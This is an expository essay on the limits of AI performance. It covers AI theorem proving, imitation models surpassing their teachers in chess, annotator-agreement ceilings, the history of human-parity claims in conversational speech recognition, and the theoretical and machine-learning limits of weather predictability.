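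The AI proofs of famous conjectures in 2026 resemble Go more than they resemble medicine. Whether a proof is valid depends only on whether each step follows from earlier ones, and a proof-checking program such as Lean can test that without measuring anything. A system can therefore try thousands of proofs, throw away the failures and train on whatever passes. For a statement that the axioms settle, the answer has zero entropy given the axioms. The only obstacle is computation, as with a pseudorandom string. (The axioms leave some statements undecided, but that limits people just as much.)

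Medicine has no such checker, and confirming a doubtful diagnosis can take a biopsy or months of waiting. The proofs are strong evidence that machine reasoning isn't limited to the human level, but they aren't evidence that hospital data contain answers doctors have missed. The results from retinal photographs are better evidence for that, even though the networks that analyzed them were far weaker than the models that prove theorems.

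### Learning from weaker teachers

The common objection that a system trained on human output can't do better than its teachers applies only to systems that imitate people. AlphaGo Zero had no human teachers, and the retinal networks learned from each patient's recorded sex, not from doctors' opinions of the photographs. Even an imitator may have to make inferences that its source never made, as Finzi and colleagues' cellular automaton experiments showed. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) studied a simpler way for imitators to outperform their sources.

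They start by proving the objection right in one case. Suppose k experts answer the same questions, and expert i gives answer y to question x with probability fᵢ(y|x). A model that imitates them perfectly learns the average:

f̄(y|x) = (1/k) Σ fᵢ(y|x)

If the model picks its answers at random from this average, its expected score is the average of the experts' scores, so it can't beat the best expert.

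The result changes when the model favors its most probable answer, which engineers control with a setting called temperature. At a temperature of 1, the model follows the probabilities it learned, and near 0 it almost always gives the most probable answer. If every player in a chess position finds the best move 40% of the time and plays each of six bad moves 10% of the time, a model trained on their games also finds the best move 40% of the time at a temperature of 1. Near 0, it almost always finds the best move, because the players' errors are spread across six moves and the best move is still the most common. But if 60% of the players make the same mistake, the model near 0 almost always makes it too and does worse than the players it learned from.

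To test this, the team trained models with 50 million parameters on games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models saw the moves as text, without the board or the rules. One learned only from players rated up to 1000, another up to 1300 and a third up to 1500.

| Highest-rated player in the training games | Model's rating at a temperature near 0 |
|---|---|
| 1000 | about 1500 |
| 1300 | about 1500 |
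| 1500 | no higher than its teachers |

Most of the improvement came from a small number of positions where the model avoided a blunder. Lowering the temperature made the first model choose the move that a strong chess engine ranked best 30% of the time, up from 23%.

To explain the third model's result, Zhang and colleagues suggest that a 1000-rated player is like a 1500-rated player who makes random mistakes, but a 1500-rated player isn't like a 2000-rated player who makes random mistakes. The stronger players' moves were indeed less varied in the positions the team could compare. 1500-rated players lack understanding, and a vote among them can't supply it. Zhang and colleagues state explicitly that removing errors is no evidence that a model could find solutions beyond any human expert. Their paper shows that imitators can surpass their teachers, but only by a margin that depends on how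 much the teachers' mistakes differ.

Abreu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) add two more routes in *A Taxonomy of Transcendence*. They invented a network of facts about fictional people and places, had simulated experts write paragraphs about it, and trained the small language model GPT-2 on the result. Voting worked well here too. When each expert had only 20% of the facts right, a model trained on 100 experts answered more than 80% of questions correctly, because the experts made different mistakes.

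The second route helps when people share the same misconceptions, as they often do. If lawyers write more about law than other people do, the most common answer to a legal question in the training text will tend to come from lawyers. A model can then be right about both law and cryptography even if no single person is right about both.

The third route, which the paper calls skill generalization, could matter most for science. If one expert knows only that A leads to B and another knows only that B leads to C, neither can conclude that A leads to C, but a model that has learned both facts might combine them. Its ability to do so depends on whether training favors reusable facts over memorized answers.

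### When people define the right answer

Some tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is offensive or an essay deserves a B, have no correct answer apart from human judgment. Test makers therefore ask people, called annotators, to label each item. Annotator agreement is how often independent annotators give the same item the same label, and it limits the scores anyone can get.

Suppose that 70% of people would call each comment on a test offensive or inoffensive in the same way, and 30% would disagree with them. The best possible system always gives the majority's answer. Its score depends on how the test maker settled the official answer:

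| Official answer comes from | Best possible score | Average person's score |
|---|---|---|
| One person | 70% | 58% |
| Majority of 5 people | 84% | 63% |
| Majority of 101 people | almost 100% | 70% |

In the first row, annotator agreement is 58%, the chance that two people both side with the majority (0.7 × 0.7) or both side against it (0.3 × 0.3). A system that reached the ceiling of 70% would beat the average person by 12 points and could be reported as superhuman, even though it only guessed what most people would say. The human error rate of 42% would also be a bad estimate of the Bayes error, which is 30%.

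Asking more people raises the ceiling but doesn't make the official answers more accurate. If most doctors misread a certain shadow on an X-ray, a test based on doctors' labels counts a correct reading as an error. Speech recognition tests have the same problem, because people type the reference transcripts and make mistakes. A test can show that a system is better than the experts only if its answers come from another source. For retinal photographs, the answer could be whether the patient had a heart attack within five years. Poplin and colleagues tested predictions of this outcome and got an AUC of 0.70, close to the 0.72 of a standard risk calculator that uses information such as blood pressure and cholesterol.

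### The biology argument

Amodei expects the human score in biology to be far below the ceiling because each specialist understands only a small part of the subject. He has in mind something like the skill generalization that Abreu and colleagues describe. Suppose 100 specialists each know a different 1% of the facts. For two facts picked at random, there's a 99% chance that no specialist knows both. If discoveries often come from putting two facts together, a system that knew all the facts could try a huge number of combinations that no specialist could.

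Connecting findings from separate groups of papers has worked at least once without AI. In 1986 the information scientist Don Swanson noticed that one group of papers described how fish oil affects the blood and another described blood abnormalities in Raynaud's syndrome, a condition that cuts off circulation to the fingers. Almost nobody had connected the two. He proposed fish oil as a treatment, and a small trial later found some benefit.

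But specialties formed around related facts, so most useful combinations of facts may each fall within a single field, where someone has probably tried them. In that case, a system with knowledge of every field would save biologists a lot of reading but predict little that they couldn't.

If a system had absorbed the literature of every specialty but predicted the results of new experiments no better than the relevant specialist, breadth would be worth less than Amodei thinks. A stricter test would compare the system with specialists who could talk to each other. If an immunologist and a geneticist together matched it, the obstacle would have been communication between people, and the ceiling could still be close to what people can already do. Microsoft's diagnosis study can't settle this because its physicians worked alone.

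The most damaging result would be a system whose predictions improved whenever biologists gave it new kinds of measurements but hardly changed when it learned about other fields. That would mean that a lack of measurements, rather than of knowledge from other fields, had limited its predictions, and that the "room at the top" Amodei described to Fridman would become available only as fast as laboratories could measure more.

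## Speech recognition since the first claims of human parity

Speech recognition was Amodei's example of a near ceiling, because there is "only so clear I can hear your speech." In 2015 he was the first named author of a paper on Deep Speech 2, a speech recognizer built at the Chinese company Baidu. According to McGuire (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition for Non-Native English*, the Baidu team compared the system with crowd workers on two sets of newspaper sentences and one of audiobooks, all read aloud. The workers had error rates of 5.0%, 8.1% and 5.8%, and the system had 3.6%, 5.0% and 5.3%.

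When people read aloud, a system's transcript can be checked against the printed text, but a conversation has no script, so the transcript is checked against one that a listener typed earlier. That makes it hard to tell the system's mistakes from the listener's. The history of claims about human parity is largely about people discovering this problem.

### Word error rate

To score a transcript, a program lines it up with a reference transcript and counts the wrong, missing and extra words:

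word error rate = (wrong + missing + extra words) / words in the reference

Suppose the reference is "well I'm going to see her on Tuesday", which has eight words.

| Transcript | Errors | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|
| well I'm going to see her on Thursday | "Thursday" for "Tuesday" | 1/8 = 12.5% |
| I'm gonna see her on a Tuesday | "well" and "to" missing, "gonna" for "going", "a" added | 4/8 = 50% |

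The first transcript gets the day wrong, while the second keeps the meaning but has an error rate four times as high. If the scoring rules accept "gonna" for "going to", the second transcript's rate falls to 25%. Real tests need many such rules for contractions, hesitations and spellings. Extra words in a transcript can also push the rate above 100%.

Lower is better here, so the ceiling is the lowest word error rate that any system could reach against a given reference.

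### How often people get a telephone call wrong

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology assembled the standard test in 2000. In one part, Switchboard, strangers discuss an assigned topic by telephone. In the other, CallHome, friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. Each part has 40 speakers and about 21,500 words. For years, researchers said that people got 4% of the words wrong when transcribing this kind of speech, a figure that came from an unpublished "personal communication".

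Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, measured how accurately people transcribe the calls used to test Microsoft's system. Microsoft already sent dozens of hours of recordings to a transcription company every week, and one week the team added the test calls without comment. One professional typed each transcript from scratch and a second corrected it. Both heard short segments from one side of the call at a time, as Microsoft's system did.

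The system came out slightly ahead on both parts. Its lead on Switchboard was 0.1 percentage points, or about 21 words.

IBM's researchers thought Microsoft's human error rates looked high and ran their own experiment, reported in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (Saon, Kurata and colleagues, 2017). They hired three transcribers with good records and taught them the conventions used in the reference transcripts. Each transcriber took 12 to 14 times the length of the recordings to produce a first version, which a fourth, senior transcriber then checked.

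| | Switchboard | CallHome |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's professionals | 5.9% | 11.3% |
| Microsoft's system | 5.8% | 11.0% |
| IBM's best transcriber, after checking | 5.1% | 6.8% |
| IBM's system | 5.5% | 10.3% |

By IBM's measurement, no system had reached human parity on either part, and on CallHome parity was "a distant dream".

Choosing the best of three transcribers by their scores on the test itself slightly overstates human accuracy, but the other two also beat Microsoft's professionals, with error rates of 5.2% and 5.6% on Switchboard and 7.6% and 7.8% on CallHome. The extra checking doesn't explain much of the CallHome difference either, since IBM's transcribers had error rates between 6.9% and 8.7% even before it. Saon and colleagues found that their best transcriber left out far fewer words than Microsoft's had.

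Stolcke and Droppo (2017), two members of the Microsoft team, offered another reason in *Comparing Human and Machine Errors in Conversational Speech Transcription*. IBM's researchers had told them that IBM's transcribers could hear the whole conversation. Someone who has listened to a family talk for five minutes is used to the voices and knows who and what they are talking about. If this is the reason, the two experiments tested different tasks, because IBM's transcribers had more information.

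Knowing the conventions also helps, though it has nothing to do with hearing. One of the CallHome references contains the name "Bentsy", a spelling no stranger could have known. IBM's best transcriber wrote "Benji" ten times, and Microsoft's professionals wrote "Bensi" seven times.

IBM's figures matter more to the question of a ceiling because they are the better human scores. Microsoft's are more useful to someone deciding whether to replace a transcription company with a program. Even IBM's figures aren't the best that people could achieve. Stolcke and Droppo point out that more transcribers could work on each call, or discuss the words they disagree about, and they ask where to draw the line on human effort.

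The experiments also gave an early example of a system that made fewer errors than the people who transcribed its training data. Most of Microsoft's training transcripts were made with a "quick" method, in which two transcribers differ on about 9.6% of words. A system trained on them could still reach an error rate of 5.8%, probably because the transcribers' mistakes canceled out, as the chess players' did.

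### Whether people and machines make the same errors

If unclear sound caused most of the errors, people and machines should struggle with the same speech. Stolcke and Droppo checked this with Microsoft's transcripts. Across the 40 speakers in each part, the correlation between the human and machine error rates was 0.65 on Switchboard and 0.73 on CallHome. (A correlation of 1 would mean that one rate perfectly predicted the other.)

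The correlation also helped settle a worry that familiar speakers had inflated the machine's score. Saon and colleagues had noticed that 36 of the 40 Switchboard test speakers also appear in the training data, in other conversations. Microsoft's system had an average error rate of 5.9% on those 36 and 7.5% on the other four. But the human transcribers, who hadn't trained on any of the speakers, had almost the same gap, 6.0% and 7.7%, because the four new speakers were harder to understand.

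Most of the common errors were the same too, such as "was" for "is", "a" for "the", and a missing "I". At a conference, Stolcke and Droppo showed visitors pairs of faulty transcripts and asked which one a person had made. The visitors were right in 188 of 353 attempts, or 53%, about what guessing would give. They couldn't listen to the recordings, though.

The one clear difference between the two sets of errors was that the system often wrote "uh-huh" when a speaker had said "uh". It did this 29 times on Switchboard and 45 times on CallHome, while the people did so only four or five times. Speakers say "uh" to show that they want to go on talking and "uh-huh" to invite the other person to go on, so people rarely confuse them. The recordings contained enough information to tell the two apart, but the system wasn't using it.

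Errors shared by the human and machine transcripts are weaker evidence of unclear audio than they seem, because both transcripts were scored against the same references. A mistake in a reference counts as an error for both, and speakers with messy speech probably have the least accurate references. Either mumbling or bad references would therefore make human and machine error rates correlate.

*Revisiting Parity of Human vs. Machine Conversational Speech Transcription* (Mansfield, Ng and colleagues, 2021) later studied the same transcripts and separated missing words from misheard ones. The people's errors were mostly missing words, while the system's were mostly misheard ones. On CallHome, the system left out 49% fewer words than the people. The people missed over 13% of conversational words such as "um", "yeah" and "well". The system missed 65% fewer of these but misheard 81% more.

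Mansfield and colleagues suggest that transcribers may skip difficult passages to save effort. They also note that listeners use small words like "um" during a conversation without being aware of them. Transcribers who leave out "um" have usually heard it, so human word error rates overstate how often people mishear.

They also tried to reproduce the original scores but couldn't, because nobody had published the details of how Microsoft cleaned up the text. They used their own rules, which counted "I'm" as one word instead of two. The change of rules alone raised the people's error rates from 5.9% and 11.3% to 7.0% and 14.0%, and the system's from 5.8% and 11.0% to 6.9% and 12.9%. The original claim of parity rested on gaps of 0.1 and 0.3 points, while a reasonable change of rules moved the scores by 1 to 3 points.

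### From superhuman scores to the "limit of the benchmark"

Systems kept improving on the same calls. *Super-Human Performance in Online Low-latency Recognition of Conversational Speech* (Nguyen, Stüker and Waibel, 2020) describes a system that combines three neural networks trained on 2,000 hours of calls and transcribes while a person is still talking. Its error rate on Switchboard was 5.0% with an average delay of about 1.8 seconds, and 5.5% with a delay of one second.

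"Superhuman" is a generous description. The human error rate used for comparison, 5.5%, is the average of Microsoft's and IBM's figures. The lead over IBM's best transcriber is 0.1 percentage points. On CallHome, the three networks had an error rate of 10.1%, far higher than the 6.8% that IBM had measured for people.

IBM's system caught up with the company's own human transcriber the following year. Tüske, Saon and Kingsbury (2021), in *On the limit of English conversational speech recognition*, combined four recognizers with several language models and reported "practically reaching the limit of the benchmark", by which they meant the human error rate. They also tested the system on calls from the 2002, 2003 and 2004 evaluations, for which IBM had human error rates too.

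| Test calls | System | People |
|---|---|---|
| Switchboard, 2000 | 4.3% | 5.1% |
| CallHome, 2000 | 6.8% | 6.8% |
| 2002 evaluation | 6.3% | 6.0% |
| 2003 evaluation | 7.2% and 5.9% on its two parts | 4.5% |
| 2004 evaluation | 5.2% | 4.7% |

The system matched or beat people only on the two sets from 2000. Tüske and colleagues acknowledge that they tuned its settings on those sets, that most Switchboard speakers appear in the training data, and that the human error rate may have been overestimated. People still did better on the other three sets, so the table is stronger evidence that the system is nearly as accurate as careful people than that it has reached a limit.

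The human error rate doesn't limit how accurate systems can be. In *Toward Zero Oracle Word Error Rate on the Switchboard Benchmark* (Faria, Janin et al., 2022), a team at the speech company Mod9 showed that the apparent limit came mostly from errors in the reference transcripts. A professional linguist listened to the Switchboard calls again and corrected the transcripts. Most of the corrections reversed changes made by a script that had expanded every contraction, such as "I'm" to "I am".

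The team then rescored the output of IBM's 2021 system. With the references and rules distributed with the test, the error rate was 4.6%, slightly above IBM's published 4.3%. A newer list of equivalent words lowered it to 4.4%, and the corrected references lowered it to 2.7%. More lenient treatment of "uh" and "uh-huh" and a few other changes reduced it to 2.3%. So about half of the errors at the supposed limit came from the references and scoring.

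Under the new scoring, two commercial services with human transcribers had error rates of 4.3% and 4.8%. The linguist who corrected the references could consult their transcripts but hadn't seen any machine's, which should have favored the human services if it favored anyone. IBM's system, however, had an unrealistic advantage because it received the calls already cut into utterances. Faria and colleagues also computed the share of transcribed words that were correct, which ignores missing words. IBM's system still led with 98.1%, compared with 97.3% and 97.5% for the human services. The commercial recognizers in the study scored below the human services.

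The "zero oracle" in the title refers to a different experiment. A recognizer generates a list of possible wordings for each phrase, then selects one. The team saved the lists from an ordinary recognizer with an error rate of about 6% and used an "oracle", a program that has the reference transcript, to pick the wording closest to it from each list. The error rate fell to 0.18%. Half of the lists had 14 wordings or fewer, though some had thousands.

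The oracle picks from the list by looking at the answer, so its 0.18% is not a reliable estimate of the ceiling. If a mumbled word could be either "her" or "a", both will be on the list, and the oracle will pick the right one even if the sound doesn't distinguish them. The experiment does show that the right words were almost always on the recognizer's list and that its errors came from choosing the wrong ones, but we can't tell how many of those choices could have been made correctly from the sound.

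### References with no single right answer

Some disagreements between transcripts can't be corrected, because neither version is wrong. *Disfluencies and Human Speech Transcription Errors* (2019) cites a study of very careful transcripts of telephone calls, in which transcribers differed on 4.1% to 4.5% of words, and 95% of those differences were "judgment calls" about contractions, rapid or difficult speech, and hesitations.

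Transcripts of the same speech differ much more in languages with less settled spelling. *Vaani Benchmark V1.0* (2026) compared three sets of transcripts of the same Hindi speech, and any two differed by 10.4% to 13.3%. When a word counted as correct if it matched either of the other two transcripts, the rate fell to 6.6%. A system scored against only one of these transcripts could therefore appear to make twice as many errors as it does.

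*Investigating Transcription Normalization in the Faetar ASR Benchmark* (2025) describes an even messier case. Transcribers of Faetar, an endangered language of southern Italy, sometimes wrote the same pronunciation in different ways. The paper warns of an "irreducible error rate", since the sound doesn't determine which version the transcriber chose. Like the clerk's 5% in the coin task, this limits the score but not how well a system can understand Faetar.

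Sometimes the correct transcript depends on what it is for. People who stutter may want a transcript of the sentence they meant to say, while a speech therapist may want every repetition. In *What Counts as an Error?*, Toyin, Umesh and Aldarmaki (2026) scored 11 recognizers on stuttered speech both ways, and the two methods ranked them differently.

The same problem affects ordinary dictation. For *Beyond Word Error Rate*, Mansoor, Bhatti and colleagues (2026) had one person read 106 messages aloud, then compared the recognizer's output with both the script and a record of what the reader actually said. The two references differed by 4.2% of words because the reader repeated words and made corrections, so even a perfect word-for-word transcript would contain errors when scored against the script. On the messages recorded in a quiet room, Google's Gemini recognizer had an error rate of 6.9%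 against the script and 3.7% against the spoken words. In a mode that tidies up speech, its error rate was 3.9% against the script and 4.6% against the spoken words.

A speech recognition system can also learn the errors in a benchmark's reference transcripts. *Towards Quantifying Benchmark Optimization in ASR Models* (2026) proposes a test for this that uses recordings of parliamentary speeches whose reference transcripts have many known errors. The test counts how often a model reproduces the transcript's error instead of writing the word that was spoken. A model that did this often could score better than one that transcribed the audio perfectly, so a record score may reflect how well a model fits the benchmark more than how well it recognizes speech.

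### Speech that systems still get wrong

*A linguistic evaluation of transcription errors* (Harrington, Wormald and Buckley, 2026) reports that the best systems on a popular public leaderboard had an average word error rate of about 4.4% in November 2026. The top system's rate was about 2% on read speech and between 5% and 12% on spontaneous speech. We can't tell how much of this error comes from the systems without knowing how accurate the reference transcripts are. It helps to compare results with those from a second person, another recognizer, and the same words spoken under other conditions.

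The Pew Research Center made the first comparison while transcribing about 172,000 hours of American religious radio. *A large-scale corpus of religious radio broadcast transcripts from webstream recordings* (Bestvater, Chapekis and colleagues, 2026) reports a machine error rate of 5.14% on 599 clips checked against human transcripts. On 100 clips that a second person also transcribed, the two human transcripts differed by 2.57%. The researchers call the gap between the machine and human rates modest.

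The gap between the recognizer and people is probably larger than it looks. If the two transcribers made errors equally often and rarely on the same words, each was wrong on about 1.3% of words, half the rate at which they disagreed. The recognizer's 5.14% error rate includes errors in the reference, about 1.3%, so the recognizer itself was wrong on about 3.9% of words, three times as often as a person. This estimate is rough because the human comparison covers only a sixth of the clips, and the transcribers and the recognizer may have made some of the same mistakes. The recognizer was a free model that OpenAI released in 2024, so newer ones may do better. Still, this one made many errors that clear references and attentive listening would have avoided.

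The machine's error rate was 3.9% on sermons, 7.6% when listeners called in, and 7.3% on clips with poor audio. Callers are harder for people too, but the study reports human disagreement only for the whole sample.

For the second comparison, *Measuring the Verifier's Floor* (Borodin, Kudryavtsev and colleagues, 2026) ran three recognizers on the same 500 audiobook sentences. One of the three missed 1.5% of common words and 33% of very rare ones, which occur less than once in about three million words. For 54% of all the words it missed, at least one of the other two wrote the correct word from the same recording. On a second set of recordings, the share was 55%.

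The recordings evidently contained enough information to identify those words. The other recognizers may have guessed some of them from the rest of the sentence, but that context is also part of the recording. The result has the same weakness as the oracle experiment, though. When three recognizers output "stile", "style" and "still", one of them may be right even if no system can tell which.

Unclear audio doesn't explain all of the other 46% either. All three recognizers missed 22% of the very rare words, and Borodin and colleagues give three possible reasons: unclear audio, dialect forms that the systems "correct" (such as "hisself" to "himself"), and blind spots that the systems share.

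The third comparison is between normal and whispered speech. Mansoor and colleagues tested eleven live recognizers on recordings of 107 people who read the same passage both ways. Gemini's error rate rose from 0.9% to 1.1% when people whispered, while Zoom's rose from 0.9% to 25.0%. The passage is famous, and the systems may have seen it in training, but the result was similar on the study's own messages, which were new. When those were whispered, the error rate was 5.0% for Gemini and 34.7% for Zoom.

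Qwen, an open model that the researchers ran themselves, missed 32% of the whispered words in the messages, largely because a separate program that detects speech had discarded much of the audio. After the researchers relaxed that program's settings, Qwen missed 5.7%. A researcher who had tested only Qwen might have concluded that whispers don't carry enough information to make out the words.

No system did well with a distant microphone and several people talking in the background. Error rates on these recordings ranged from 38.7% to 94.9%, and most of the errors were missing words. Because no system succeeded and the study didn't test people, the results don't show whether the words were recoverable.

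*Moravec's Paradox* (2025) also compared people with a recognizer on similar speech, but less carefully. People got 80% of the key words right when the noise was as loud as the speech, and nearly all of the listeners could repeat one voice from among several. The recognizer had error rates above 80% in heavy noise and mixed up overlapping speakers. The study had only nine volunteers, took some of its human figures from earlier work and tested only one recognizer, so its exact numbers aren't very reliable. But the gap is so wide that people were probably much better than that recognizer.

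Accents cause recognition errors even in clean recordings. Harrington and colleagues tested an open recognizer on 13 young men from Bradford and Leicester, recorded in a quiet room with a microphone worn at the neck, and it got about 10% of the content wrong. It recognized "Leicester" correctly 8 times out of 13, and its errors included "less time" and "let's". The linguists could hear the word each time, so the errors were due to the system.

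McGuire found in 2025 that the best of five systems got 5.4% of words wrong when non-native speakers read English sentences, by a slightly different formula that counts extra words in the total. Emirati Arabic was far harder for the eleven systems that Mansoor and colleagues tested, with error rates between 49% and 62% at default settings. The dialect has no standard spelling, so part of the measured error probably comes from the reference transcripts, but nobody has separated that part from the systems' own mistakes.

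### How much the sound leaves unsettled

The limit Amodei had in mind would remain even if the reference transcripts were correct and the system were as good as it could be. Some of this limit is easy to prove, because "Bessy" and "Bessie" sound identical. If nothing else in the recording shows which spelling is right, no listener can do better than choose the more common one.

This limit is much harder to measure, because the usual tests exclude the speech it affects most. Harrington and colleagues went over their 65 minutes of speech several times and still couldn't make out 69 stretches. They reasonably left these out of the error count, since they had no correct transcript to compare with the recognizer's output. The recognizer wrote words for 57 of the 69 anyway. An error rate computed this way doesn't cover the speech that was hardest to hear.

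Even if three linguists can't make out a stretch of speech, a system might, because the recording may contain something people don't notice, as with the retinal photographs. To find out, researchers need recordings where the words are known from a script, as in the whispering experiment.

Whether speech is unclear also depends on what the listener knows. Stolcke and Droppo list a lack of context and shared knowledge among the sources of ambiguity in conversation, especially between relatives. A sister who hears "I saw B- yesterday" may know who it was. More context from the same call, or video of the speaker's lips, could clarify words that the sound alone does not.

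The clearest case is a Czech speaker with a severe speech impairment, described in *Personalized Automatic Speech Recognition for a Dysarthric and Tracheostomic Speaker* (2026). The researchers played short recordings to strangers and to four of the speaker's assistants, and counted errors by letter. The strangers averaged 118%, so they understood practically nothing. The assistants averaged 71%, and the best of them, at 42%, beat a recognizer trained for this speaker. That assistant was used to listening without seeing the speaker and had a good idea of what the recordings were likely to contain. Someone with the right experience can therefore recover much of this speech, even though it seems close to pure noise to a stranger.

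Amodei's remark therefore holds in principle, and it describes the case of clear telephone English well. A 2021 system had an error rate of 2.3% on such speech, measured against corrected references. Even if every remaining error were avoidable, accuracy could rise by only 2.3 points, so the ceiling there is near.

His explanation fits the evidence less well. The error rates of 4% to 6% that people took for the limit of hearing came largely from contractions, skipped "um"s and disputed spellings. IBM's system went well below those rates once someone corrected the reference transcripts. Error rates are still many times higher in noise, in crowds, in many dialects and for people with speech impairments. Some of the words in such speech must be unrecoverable, but better recognizers and more experienced listeners have repeatedly recovered words that seemed lost, and no one has yet measured how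 many can't be recovered.

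## Weather, protein structures and solved games

Researchers had to infer the limit of speech recognition from the scores of people and machines, but a few other fields have independent estimates of their limits. Decades before neural networks made useful weather forecasts, meteorologists estimated how far ahead anyone could forecast the weather. Biologists can determine the structure of the same protein twice and see how much the results differ. Computers have calculated perfect play for some games.

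### Why better measurements stop helping

In the logistic map, a thousandfold improvement in the starting measurement always adds ten steps to the forecast, so there is no fixed limit on how far ahead it can be forecast. The atmosphere may be harder to predict. Lorenz (1969), in *The predictability of a flow which possesses many scales of motion*, proposed that some fluids follow exact laws and yet are "observationally indistinguishable from indeterministic systems". Two nearly identical states of such a fluid become as different as two states picked at random within a fixed time, however small the initial difference.

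The reason is that small features of a flow change faster than large ones. An error in the position of a cloud soon spoils the forecast for the storm around it, and later the forecast for the whole weather system. Suppose an error takes 5 days to spread from features 2,500 km wide to features 5,000 km wide. In one common kind of turbulence, each halving of the width cuts this time by 37%. An error that starts in infinitely small features then needs

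5 × (1 + 0.63 + 0.63² + …) = 5 / (1 − 0.63) ≈ 13.5 days

to reach a width of 5,000 km.

| Largest features with errors at the start | Days until the error reaches 5,000 km |
|---|---|
| 2,500 km | 5.0 |
| 1,250 km | 8.1 |
| 625 km | 10.1 |
| 5 km | 13.4 |
| 5 m | 13.5 |

Measuring the whole atmosphere at a resolution of 5 meters instead of 5 kilometers would extend the forecast by about three hours. Lorenz calculated that individual clouds can be predicted about an hour ahead, ordinary weather systems a few days ahead, and the largest patterns a few weeks ahead.

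The argument holds only if small features carry enough of the wind's energy. If the energy falls off too steeply as features get smaller, small features don't change faster than large ones, so each halving in size adds the same number of days and the sum has no limit. *A generalization of Lorenz's model for the predictability of flows* (Rotunno and Snyder, 2008) gives the main objection to Lorenz's model, which is that he combined equations for two-dimensional flow with a gentle fall-off in energy at the scale of ordinary weather systems. In the real atmosphere, the fall-off is steep at that scale and becomes gentle only below about 400 km. This changes the number of days, but the horizon stays finite as long as the gentle fall-off continues to very small sizes, because whether the sum converges depends only on the terms for the smallest features.

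The familiar figure of two weeks comes from a 1966 report by Jule Charney and colleagues, which predates Lorenz's paper. They found that errors in an early computer model of the atmosphere doubled every five days, and extrapolated the figure from that rate.

### Estimates from simulated twins

Nobody can observe the limit directly. Selz and Craig (2023) point out in *Can Artificial Intelligence-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?* that this would require making an exact copy of the Earth, disturbing it slightly, and waiting to see what happened. Researchers instead run a physics-based computer model several times from almost the same starting state and record how long the runs stay alike.

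In the most detailed simulations, the errors grow first in areas of heavy rain, and the clouds in two runs are unrelated after 6 to 12 hours. The differences then spread outward as waves in the air and finally grow with the large weather systems.

In simulations detailed enough to represent storms, the estimated horizon is about 17 days in the middle latitudes and more than 20 in the tropics. *Can AI-Based Weather Prediction Models Simulate the Butterfly Effect?*, Selz and Craig's 2026 follow-up, reduced the starting differences in steps from the size of today's errors to a thousandth of that. Each step added less time than the one before, and the horizon leveled off at 12 to 13 days. Selz and Craig counted a forecast as useless once the differences between runs reached a quarter of their maximum, so tolerating larger errors would give a longer horizon.

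The limit also applies to a single forecast of each day's weather. Averaging many forecasts cancels some of the random errors, and one study found that averaged forecasts had skill out to about 23 days.

### How close current forecasts are

Forecasters often call a forecast useful while its anomaly correlation stays above 0.6. This is the correlation between predicted and actual departures from normal conditions for the time of year. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that Huawei's neural network Pangu-Weather meets that standard for 9.3 days when it predicts pressure patterns about 5 km up. Learned models like Pangu-Weather have beaten the best physics-based models in forecasts of up to 10 days, and they run at least 10,000 times faster.

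That leaves a gap of several days below the simulated limit, and better neural networks may not be able to close much of it. idw's *The limits of weather forecasting* (2024), a research press release, reports an estimate that forecasters would have to remove 80% to 90% of the error in their starting data to reach the limit, which would extend forecasts by four or five days. If so, the ceiling with today's starting data may be only slightly above current scores, while two weeks is the ceiling even with the best starting data anyone could ever collect. A learning system could still improve the starting data, since forecasters estimate the state of the whole atmosphere from scattered observations and may not be using all the information in them.

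Errors spreading from small weather features to larger ones probably aren't what limits forecasts now. Durran and Gingrich (2014) suggested that errors already present in the largest features often make forecasts inaccurate. Selz and Craig agree that this spread, which they call the butterfly effect, becomes the main limit only when starting errors fall to about a tenth of their present size.

Today's machine-learning weather models learned to forecast from about 40 years of data. Lorenz and others had doubted that anyone could forecast the weather from past data alone, and one estimate put the data required at 10³⁰ years. That estimate applied to a method that looks for a past day that closely matches today and predicts that the same weather will follow. Neural networks can learn general patterns and apply what happened in one region to another. People had misread the estimate as a limit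 on what any method could learn from the data.

### A month of skill in hindsight

The strongest challenge to the two-week limit came from a learned model. Vonich and Hakim (2025), in *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, used GraphCast, a neural network from Google DeepMind that predicts the weather six hours ahead and then feeds its prediction back in to go further. They started from ERA5, a reconstruction of past weather that combines observations with a physics-based model, and proceeded as follows:

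1. Run a two-day forecast and compare it with what happened.
2. Calculate how each number in the starting state affected the error, and adjust them all slightly to reduce it.
3. Repeat this up to 100 times, then lengthen the forecast by three days and start again.

They did this for 732 starting times in 2020. The error in ten-day forecasts fell by 86% on average and by at least 77% in every case. For 61 of these starting times, they continued to 32 days with more precise arithmetic, and the forecasts stayed useful for 27.5 days by the 0.6 standard. Some skill was detectable until day 33.

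No one could have made these forecasts at the time, because the method requires data on the later weather. But Vonich and Hakim argue that the forecasts are still evidence against the two-week limit. If small-scale errors ruin every forecast within two weeks, no starting state should give a skillful forecast of the real atmosphere on day 30, yet they found such a state every time. They suggest that small-scale errors may affect the large patterns only weakly.

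I don't think this follows. Lorenz's limit concerns what a forecaster can know at the start, and later observations can fill in what was missing. Someone who has watched 40 steps of the logistic map can work out the starting value to about one part in a trillion and then reproduce all 40 steps, but that doesn't mean they could have predicted them from an ordinary measurement.

Their result is also still surprising because GraphCast followed the real weather for a month without representing clouds or storms. Its grid points were about 100 km apart, so adjusting the starting states could not have corrected errors in clouds or storms, which is puzzling if those errors matter so much. The adjusted starting states may have contained information about the later weather in a form that only GraphCast could use. A starting state has millions of adjustable numbers, only 1.6% as many as the 32 days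 of weather it had to match. But neighboring points on a weather map are so alike that the weather contains far fewer independent facts than numbers.

Vonich and Hakim's own checks give some evidence that the adjustments did more than correct mistakes in ERA5. When they gave the adjusted starting states to Pangu-Weather, its error fell by 21% at best, on day 4, while GraphCast's fell by 62% on the same day. If the adjustments had only corrected ERA5, both models should have improved by about the same amount, though Pangu-Weather could use only part of the adjusted data. Some of the corrections were probably real, however, because the adjustments were about as large as typical errors in weather data. On average they also strengthened the circulation that lifts air near the equator and lowers it in the subtropics, and weather balloon measurements suggest that ERA5 underestimates part of this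 flow.

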